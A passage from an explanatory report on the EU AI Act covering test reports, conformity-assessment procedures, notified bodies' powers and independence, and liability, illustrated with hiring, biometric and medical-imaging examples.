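Accreditation makes a laboratory's report more credible, and an authority may well take it into account, but the AI Act doesn't require it to.

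#### A presumption that testing can help to earn

Article 42(1) requires the authority to presume that a high-risk system complies with Article 10(4) if the provider trained and tested it on data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting of its intended use. Article 10(4) requires data sets to take account of that setting.

A laboratory that draws its test cases from job applications to Portuguese hospitals can document the test data for a provider who wants to sell the hiring program to those hospitals. Its report describes the domain, the sampling procedure and the cases. The presumption also depends on the training data, which the provider has to document. If the licensed language model came with no information about its training, the provider may be able to do this only for the examples it added itself.

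Laboratory reports will also become more useful once the Commission has cited standards that require tests, because the presumption of conformity applies only to a provider who has followed the standard. For the cybersecurity standard, the natural proof would be a report showing that a laboratory carried out its tests and stating how much the attacker knew and what the acceptance criteria were.

### Test reports in the technical documentation

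Until then, a report serves in law mainly as part of the technical documentation, which every provider of a high-risk system must prepare before sale, keep up to date and hold for authorities for ten years after the product goes on the market. Under Annex IV of the Act, this documentation includes the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, any potentially discriminatory impacts and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendments also reduced the burden on somewhat larger firms, according to the Future of Life Institute.

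A test report is only useful here if an authority can match it to the product. It should identify the exact version and settings tested, the intended use, how the laboratory selected the test cases, the pass thresholds and the date they were set. A two-page summary with a seal and an overall score would omit most of the information that Annex IV requires.

Read literally, the word "all" means that if the hiring program failed at one laboratory in March and passed at another in May, both reports belong in the file. This would help because no laboratory knows how often a provider has tried elsewhere. A provider might argue, perhaps correctly, that the March report concerned an earlier prototype. But leaving out a relevant failure is risky, because a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide annual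 turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

### Test reports in contracts

Customers can give a test result the legal force that the Act doesn't. An employer could agree with the hiring company that

- the program will wrongly reject at most 5 per cent of qualified applicants in a described domain
- a named laboratory will check this with 95 per cent confidence
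- the company will repeat the test after every change of model
- the employer may terminate the contract if the program fails.

The employer then has a remedy for poor performance without having to show that the company broke the AI Act. The terms need to be this specific because a promise that the program "has passed independent testing" would be true even if the test had covered only engineers' CVs in French.

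Article 44 of the EU's 2014 procurement directive explicitly lets public buyers require a test report or certificate from a conformity assessment body as proof that a product meets a tender's specifications. Buyers must accept equivalent evidence from other qualified bodies. The directive refers to accredited bodies, so a state employment agency that wants to buy the hiring program could ask for a report from an accredited laboratory, if one exists for that kind of test.

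Compliance with a harmonised standard doesn't settle a contractual dispute. An Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, bought crushed rock for a youth centre in Dublin, and the floors and ceilings cracked because the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. A harmonised standard covered the rock. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the standard's presumption of conformity did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was of the quality the contract required. By the same reasoning, the hiring company could have a presumption of conformity under the AI Act and still owe a customer damages for bad rankings.

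### Test reports in product liability cases

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Suppose the hospital assistant leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient is seriously injured. The patient can claim compensation from the assistant's manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless, but must prove that the assistant was defective, that there was damage and that the defect caused it.

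A patient has little chance of proving a defect in software without access to the manufacturer's evidence. The directive therefore lets the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with trade secrets protected, once the patient has made a plausible case. Test reports are an obvious request. If the manufacturer refuses to comply with the order, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

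The report's contents can help either side. If a laboratory warned in May that the assistant missed allergies in old letters, and the manufacturer sold it in June without a fix, the patient's case becomes much stronger. A report of 3,000 records without a missed allergy would help the manufacturer, but it only supports a failure rate below about one in 1,000, and the patient may have been harmed by one of those rare failures. The court has to decide whether the assistant offered the safety that people are entitled to expect, and a low average failure rate is relevant to that decision but not conclusive.

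Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Independent testing tends to weaken it. A manufacturer will struggle to argue that a fault was undiscoverable if an ordinary laboratory could have found it by deleting a line from a few hundred records, whether or not the manufacturer ordered that test.

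The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the patient suffered. For a high-risk system, failure to meet the AI Act's requirements could count, but only once those requirements apply. Until then, patients must rely on rules already in force, such as those for medical devices if the assistant qualifies as one.

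The manufacturer stays liable for defects that arise from updates under its control, or from the lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A test report on version 3.2 is weak evidence about version 3.5, which is another reason to repeat the tests and keep the old results.

Rejected job applicants get little from this directive, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. Neither lost wages nor discrimination qualifies on its own. Applicants have to use anti-discrimination law instead, usually against the employer. Once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none. A laboratory's finding that the program wrongly rejected 6 per cent of qualified women and 4 per cent of qualified men could be one of those facts.

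A rejected applicant may have difficulty getting hold of the test report. In 2012 the Court of Justice decided the case of Galina Meister, a software developer in Germany whom a company had twice rejected without an interview. It held that the EU's equality directives give a rejected applicant no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that a court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information. An employer with a good test report therefore has a reason to produce it, because withholding it may make the court suspicious.

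## When the AI Act requires an outside assessor, and what the assessor does

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, someone has to decide whether it meets the AI Act's requirements, and in most cases the provider decides alone. An employer who buys the hiring program in 2028 will see a CE marking, which is the company's declaration that the program meets the legal requirements. The written declaration behind the marking lists any notified body that took part, but a hiring program's declaration lists none because no notified body is involved.

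Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The rules for regulated products changed in July 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old ones. The new rules are in a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Finding the right procedure

A provider can treat Article 43 as a series of questions and stop at the first that settles the matter:

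1. Is the system high-risk? If not, the Act requires no conformity assessment.
2. Does it belong to a product under a law in Section B of Annex I, such as a car, an aircraft or, since July 2026, a machine? Then only that law's procedure counts.
3. Does it belong to a product under a law in Section A, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift? Then the provider follows that law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added.
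4. Is it a biometric system of the kinds in point 1 of Annex III? Then the provider needs a notified body, unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications.
5. Does it have any other use on the Annex III list? Then the provider assesses it alone.

The order matters when a system fits two descriptions. For example, a medical device that recognises patients' emotions is both a Section A product and a biometric system. The July amendments clarify that its provider follows the medical device procedure.

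### The hiring program: internal control

Hiring falls under point 4 of Annex III, so the company follows Annex VI, which the Act calls internal control. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems. It also has to confirm that its design process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation. Then it signs the declaration of conformity under its sole responsibility and keeps it for ten years.

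Annex VI doesn't require any new test. Article 9 requires the testing, and the company records the results in the documentation it then uses to assess its own product. Suppose the company sets a limit of 8 per cent on the share of qualified applicants its program may wrongly reject, and its own test finds a rate of 7 per cent. The company itself then certifies that the program meets the limit.

All this applies whether or not the company follows any harmonised standard. It may hire a laboratory and add the report to the file, but the laboratory can't sign the declaration. The company also can't have a notified body do the assessment, because Article 43 requires internal control for this group. Annex XIV, a new list of the kinds of system for which a country can designate a notified body, covers biometrics and regulated products but not hiring. A "notified body certificate" for a hiring program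 would therefore be an ordinary private certificate, even if the firm that issued it is a notified body for something else.

### Remote face recognition: it depends on the standards

Suppose another company sells software that a football stadium uses to spot banned fans in the crowd. This is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing them with a database. Point 1 of Annex III also covers emotion recognition and systems that categorise people by their biometric data. It does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face.

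The provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, to show that the software meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. In late 2026, no provider could do this, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, covers quality management under Article 17. Every biometric provider will need an outside assessor unless the missing standards arrive before the rules start to apply in December 2027.

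It is less clear what happens if only some of the harmonised standards are ready. Suppose the Commission has by then cited standards on risk management, data and cybersecurity, but not the one on the accuracy of computer vision. Article 43 requires a notified body if the provider has applied "only part of" the harmonised standard, as though a single standard covered everything. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, who all work for Germany's national accreditation body, interpret the article as requiring full application. On that reading, the whole system would need a notified body if one standard were missing. A lawyer could argue that a provider who has applied every existing standard has done enough, but a company that relies on this argument and loses has sold its product without a valid assessment.

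The strict reading has an odd result, because the provider needs a notified body for everything if the standard doesn't exist, but only for the restricted part if the Commission cites the standard with a restriction.

The Commission could make internal control available by writing common specifications, which are technical rules that give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do this if the standards bodies have missed their deadline, which they have, and if it expects no harmonised standard to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. The second condition is harder to claim while the draft standards are progressing. A provider can also choose a notified body when the Act doesn't require one, for instance because the stadium's insurer insists.

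#### When the police are the customer

The stadium's supplier may pick any notified body. If the software is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead. For these uses, that authority is the data protection authority or a body with similar independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the notified body for software meant for EU institutions.

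This has the advantage that the provider doesn't choose its assessor. But the same authority later has to police the product it approved, and may be slow to notice its own mistakes. It will also need staff who can test face recognition, but data protection authorities mostly employ lawyers.

A market surveillance authority may allow a system on the market for a limited time before its assessment is complete. It may do so for exceptional reasons, such as public security, if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. When there is a specific and imminent threat to life, the police may use the system first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and discard all the results.

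### A diagnostic device: the sector's procedure

The third example is software that looks for tumours on X-rays. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires a notified body to assess nearly all such software. The manufacturer follows the usual medical device procedure, which also covers the AI Act's requirements, so one body can check compliance with both laws.

Several parts of Annex VII also apply. The assessor gets the same access to data and models as for a biometric system and can demand or run further tests. Since July 2026 it must also assess the quality management system under Article 17 and keep that system under surveillance. This amendment largely answers Jacobs and colleagues, who had criticised the earlier text for lacking such a rule. They compared the procedures in all the Section A laws and found that many include no audit of how the manufacturer works, so a notified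 body could have approved a sample product without checking whether anyone would monitor the AI after sale.

Some sector laws, such as the one on toys, let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps this option, but only for a manufacturer that has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Until those exist, manufacturers can't use the option. The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that a product doesn't automatically need an outside assessor because it contains a high-risk AI system. That is correct, but these products still need one while the standards are missing.

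Another of Jacobs and colleagues' objections still holds. If the sector law doesn't require a third-party assessment of the product, an AI safety component in it isn't high-risk under this route, so the provider doesn't have to follow the risk management, data and accuracy rules either. For example, most custom-made medical devices need no notified body, even in classes that otherwise require one. Software that a manufacturer builds for one patient could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even though its errors might kill that patient. Legislators decided which products need third-party assessment with conventional products in mind, and adding AI can make a product riskier than its old category suggests.

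#### Machinery, and perhaps medical devices, under their own law

Since machinery moved from Section A to Section B, Article 43 and Annex VII no longer apply to an AI safety component in a machine such as an industrial robot. However, Jacobs and colleagues point out that the EU's 2023 machinery regulation itself requires third-party involvement for safety functions that use machine learning with fully or partly self-evolving behaviour. The assessor's powers now come from machinery law, and they will include AI-specific checks only to the extent that the Commission adds them.

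In December 2025 the Commission proposed the same move for medical devices. The legislators did not include it when they amended the Act in July 2026, so medical devices stayed in Section A. A manufacturer of X-ray software should plan for the joint assessment and follow the proposal, because adopting it would change which rules the notified body applies.

### Systems that the AI Office supervises

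Most providers answer to a national authority, but the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for two groups of systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that made the model. The second is systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. If a system in either group needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment under the new Article 75(1e).

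This will rarely happen, because Annex III systems other than biometric ones don't need an outside assessor, and the first group excludes regulated products. A likely case is a company that trains its own general-purpose model and builds it into a tool that recognises callers' emotions from their voices. The hiring company licenses its model from another firm, so the AI Office would not supervise it on this ground. Even if the model's maker sold a hiring program itself, that program would go through internal control.

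The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, so the AI Office doesn't need its own laboratory. The Commission can immediately withdraw the task from a body that performs poorly. The provider pays the body directly, but the text suggests that the Commission selects the body. That would be a small step towards the Gujarat experiment, in which factories no longer chose their auditors. However, fees aren't fixed, and nobody has to repeat part of the tests.

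### What a notified body examines

If the stadium's supplier picks a notified body, it follows the procedure in Annex VII. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this procedure largely mirrors one the EU has used for other products since 2008. The supplier applies for an assessment of its quality management system and the software's technical documentation, and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body.

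Notified bodies must also tell each other which approvals and certificates they have refused, suspended or withdrawn. A provider refused by one body can still apply to another, but the second body will have been told of the refusal. Laboratories that do voluntary testing have no such arrangement.

#### The quality system and the documents

The body first decides whether the quality management system meets Article 17 and gives the supplier its conclusions and reasons. The supplier must report any intended change to the approved system, and the body decides whether to reassess it.

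The body then reads the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary for its work, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if appropriate. This would let it find data leakage like that in the first pneumonia detector. For the stadium software, it could check whether any volunteer in the accuracy test also appears in the training photographs.

It is unclear how this access fits with Article 4a, which bars other parties from accessing sensitive data used for bias checks. The supplier and the body would be wise to agree before the assessment how to handle this, for example by having the supplier's staff run the body's calculations on those records.

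#### Further tests

The body may ask the supplier for more evidence or more tests. For example, a supplier may set a limit of 0.5 per cent on the false positive rate for every group of visitors. Its file describes 2,000 searches for people who are not on the list, with four false positives, a rate of 0.2 per cent. But only 60 of those searches were for women over 65. None produced a false positive, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that the group's rate is below about 5 per cent. The body can ask the supplier to run about 600 searches for this group, which would be enough to support the 0.5 per cent limit if none produced a false positive.

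If the notified body isn't satisfied with the supplier's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate. Annex VII doesn't specify how many test cases are enough or when a body should be dissatisfied. Even where outside assessment is compulsory, a body that finds the supplier's tests convincing can issue the certificate without running the software, so a buyer who wants to know whether anyone independent tested the product has to ask.

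A notified body doesn't have to be a testing laboratory. The European association of accreditation bodies recommends accrediting Annex VII assessors under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certifying products, because their work goes beyond auditing the quality system. Testing laboratories have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17025. A notified body can subcontract tests to a laboratory if the provider agrees and the laboratory meets the same requirements as the notified body. The notified body stays fully responsible for the result and needs staff who can judge the laboratory's work. Subcontracting is probably the main way an independent laboratory can take part in an official assessment.

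#### The model itself

The body can demand access to the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

A security tester would prefer to start with access to the model's parameters, since white-box attacks are usually stronger, but Annex VII requires the body to begin with documents, data and tests that use only the software's answers. The body could then argue that such tests can't come close enough to the worst case. It is unclear whether that would count as having exhausted all reasonable means, and the first disputes will probably be about this. A supplier that licenses the model also has to make sure that its contract lets it provide access to the parameters, because it may not have them itself.

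#### The certificate and surveillance

If the software meets the requirements, the body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate". The name is accurate, since the body has mainly assessed documents. If the software doesn't meet the requirements, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. If the training data is at fault, the supplier must retrain the model before applying again. The supplier can also appeal.

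Afterwards the body periodically audits the supplier to check that it still follows its quality system. The body may visit the premises where the supplier designs, develops and tests its software, and may retest the certified software. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits. It also doesn't require any of them to be unannounced, unlike the medical device rules that followed the breast implant fraud.

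### How long a certificate lasts

A certificate is valid for at most four years for systems in Annex III and five for those in Annex I. The body can extend it for further periods, up to the same limits, after a reassessment. If the body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets.

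Software can change a lot in four years, so the rule on changes matters more. A system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Selling the hiring program to universities for choosing students would be a new purpose. Replacing the licensed language model with another supplier's could well affect compliance, but changing the colour of the buttons would not.

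If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the documentation don't count as substantial. The hiring company could plan its updates in a similar way, for instance by committing to install a new version of the model only if the program still passes a fixed test on 2,000 new applications. It would be easier to show that a later change was part of a precise plan like this than part of a general promise to improve the model from time to time.

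The hiring company decides for itself whether a change is substantial. The stadium's supplier must tell its notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. Both procedures can miss an update that the model's supplier makes without telling anyone.

### What authorities can examine later

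Even if the hiring company uses internal control, a market surveillance authority can examine the program at any time after it goes on sale. The table compares the authority's powers with those of a notified body and of a laboratory that the provider hires.

| | Hired laboratory | Notified body under Annex VII | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | If the contract allows | Yes | Yes |
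| Training and test data | If the contract allows | Full access where relevant and necessary | Full access where relevant and necessary |
| Own tests | If the contract allows | If the provider's tests don't satisfy it | Yes |
| Model parameters | If the contract allows | As a last resort | No separate rule |
| Source code | If the contract allows | No separate rule | As a last resort |

The authority may see the source code only if this is necessary to assess conformity and if testing and audits based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The EU's general market surveillance regulation also lets authorities buy products under a false identity, which is useful if they suspect that the version on sale differs from the documented one.

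For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can also enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It may appoint independent experts and auditors to help, which is another way for outside testers to get access that a provider would not have granted.

These powers are considerable, but they only have an effect if an authority uses them. It will probably look first at products that somebody has complained about, and rejected applicants may not complain because they often don't know that a program was involved.

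### The independence rules

A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Neither the body nor its managers and assessors may take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, apart from systems the body needs for its own work. They also may not do anything, consultancy in particular, that conflicts with their independent judgement. A firm that advised the stadium's supplier on how to reduce false positives could not then certify the result.

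The body also needs liability insurance, confidentiality procedures and enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kind of AI. The national authority that designated it must monitor it and can suspend or withdraw the designation. If the authority fails to act, the Commission can do so.

But the provider still chooses and pays the assessor, except in the special cases for police and the AI Office. The Act doesn't require rotation of assessors, random assignment or repeat tests by a second body. The EU's 2008 template for product laws forbids making assessors' pay depend on the number or results of their assessments. Article 31 of the AI Act, which sets the independence rules, omits that ban, although its general duty of impartiality should also rule out such pay.

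Certification companies also sell other services. Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, reports that the British standards company BSI (not the German security office with the same initials) introduced several new schemes that October. The rules don't forbid selling voluntary tests, because this is not consultancy. But a company that tests a client's products every year and may later assess them officially has an incentive to please that client, both to keep the testing work and to win the assessment work.

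### Too few assessors

In March 2026 DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first body with accreditation for biometric systems under the Act. The Dutch accreditation council had accredited DEKRA for remote identification, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced temporary accreditation from the same council for the same three kinds of system.

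Neither company can start these assessments with accreditation alone. Accreditation only confirms that a body is competent, although DEKRA described itself as "now authorized to conduct conformity assessment". A member state must then designate the body and notify it to the Commission and the other member states. Only notified bodies may carry out these assessments under the Act, according to *Notification*, a page from the German authority, Bundesnetzagentur. By early December 2026 neither company appears to have announced that a member state had notified it. The Commission must publish a list of notified bodies and what each may assess, and a provider should check it before signing a contract.

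The last step can be quick. A body with an accreditation certificate can begin unless the Commission or another member state objects within two weeks of the notification. Without a certificate, the objection period is two months. The slow part comes earlier, because a country first needs an authority that can designate these bodies. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing one for medical devices. According to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*, the association of medical device notified bodies warned in October 2025 that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the Act. The association's members earn money from assessments, but they would also have to refuse clients if they could not get designated.

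Having few bodies also makes each one harder to replace. If a body stops this work, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, but only if another body takes responsibility for the systems and reassesses them. That would be difficult with two candidates in Europe.

#### The deadline for existing bodies

For regulated products, the legislators tried to use existing assessors. A body notified under a Section A law may also assess the AI requirements, provided somebody has checked that it meets the Act's main rules on independence and competence. It must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body with designations under several sector laws needs to apply only once, and where the sector law allows it, one procedure covers both the sector and AI Act designations.

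In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the temporary power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in late January 2028, before the high-risk rules for these products apply in August 2028. On this reading, a body could use the power only for early assessments and would need its designation by the time assessments become compulsory. Article 43 itself sets a deadline for applying but contains no statement that the power then ends. A manufacturer of X-ray software should therefore ask its notified body when the body intends to apply for designation and what it will do if the designation is late.

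### Should providers assess themselves?

The main argument for internal control is that there are too few qualified outside assessors. As an invented example, suppose providers want to sell 1,000 programs for hiring, lending and education, and each assessment takes 30 working days. Forty assessors, which would be a lot for such a new profession, could assess about 267 programs a year if each worked 200 days. The last provider would wait nearly four years. By then the first certificates would be expiring, and renewals would take up almost all the assessors' time.

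In the original Act, the legislators gave a related reason for limiting outside assessment, at least at first. The existing certifiers knew product safety, but a hiring program poses different kinds of risk. An engineer who has worked on lifts for twenty years may not know how to test whether a program that ranks job applicants is unfair to older people.

The other argument against requiring an outside assessor is cost. A small company would have to pay for an assessment before its first sale and again after every substantial modification. If that led it to delay useful improvements, the requirement could make products worse. The company also knows its program better than an outside assessor does, and it remains liable whoever does the assessment.

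The first argument against internal control is that it leaves the main decisions to the provider. The company sets the thresholds, picks the test cases, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and decides when a change needs a new assessment. Even an honest company can get these wrong because it is used to its own product, and a careless one can save money by doing them badly. If nobody complains, the evidence may go unexamined by outsiders until there is a court case.

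The boundary is also hard to justify by the size of the harm. A tool that guesses shoppers' moods to change the music needs an outside assessor until the standards are ready, while a program that decides who gets a job interview or a loan never needs one under the present rules. Once the standards exist, a provider of biometric systems can avoid the notified body by applying them fully, and the provider is the first to judge whether it has done so.

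Requiring a notified body in every case would not be enough. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have also criticised the Act for relying on private bodies under contract to the companies they assess. The pollution auditors in Gujarat were also outsiders. A notified body that reads the hiring company's file and accepts the company's own tests would add a second signature but little new evidence about how the program treats applicants.

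The shortage of assessors is a good reason for internal control in 2027, but it will be a weaker one by 2032. The Act lets the Commission extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and how much capacity notified bodies have. The Commission could therefore leave the quality system to the provider and require only an outside test of the product. For a hiring program, a test on a few thousand new job applications would probably be more useful than an audit of the company's procedures. It would need laboratories, which are easier to set up than complete certification bodies. Before requiring such a test, the Commission would have to use its power to add a category for hiring programs to Annex XIV.
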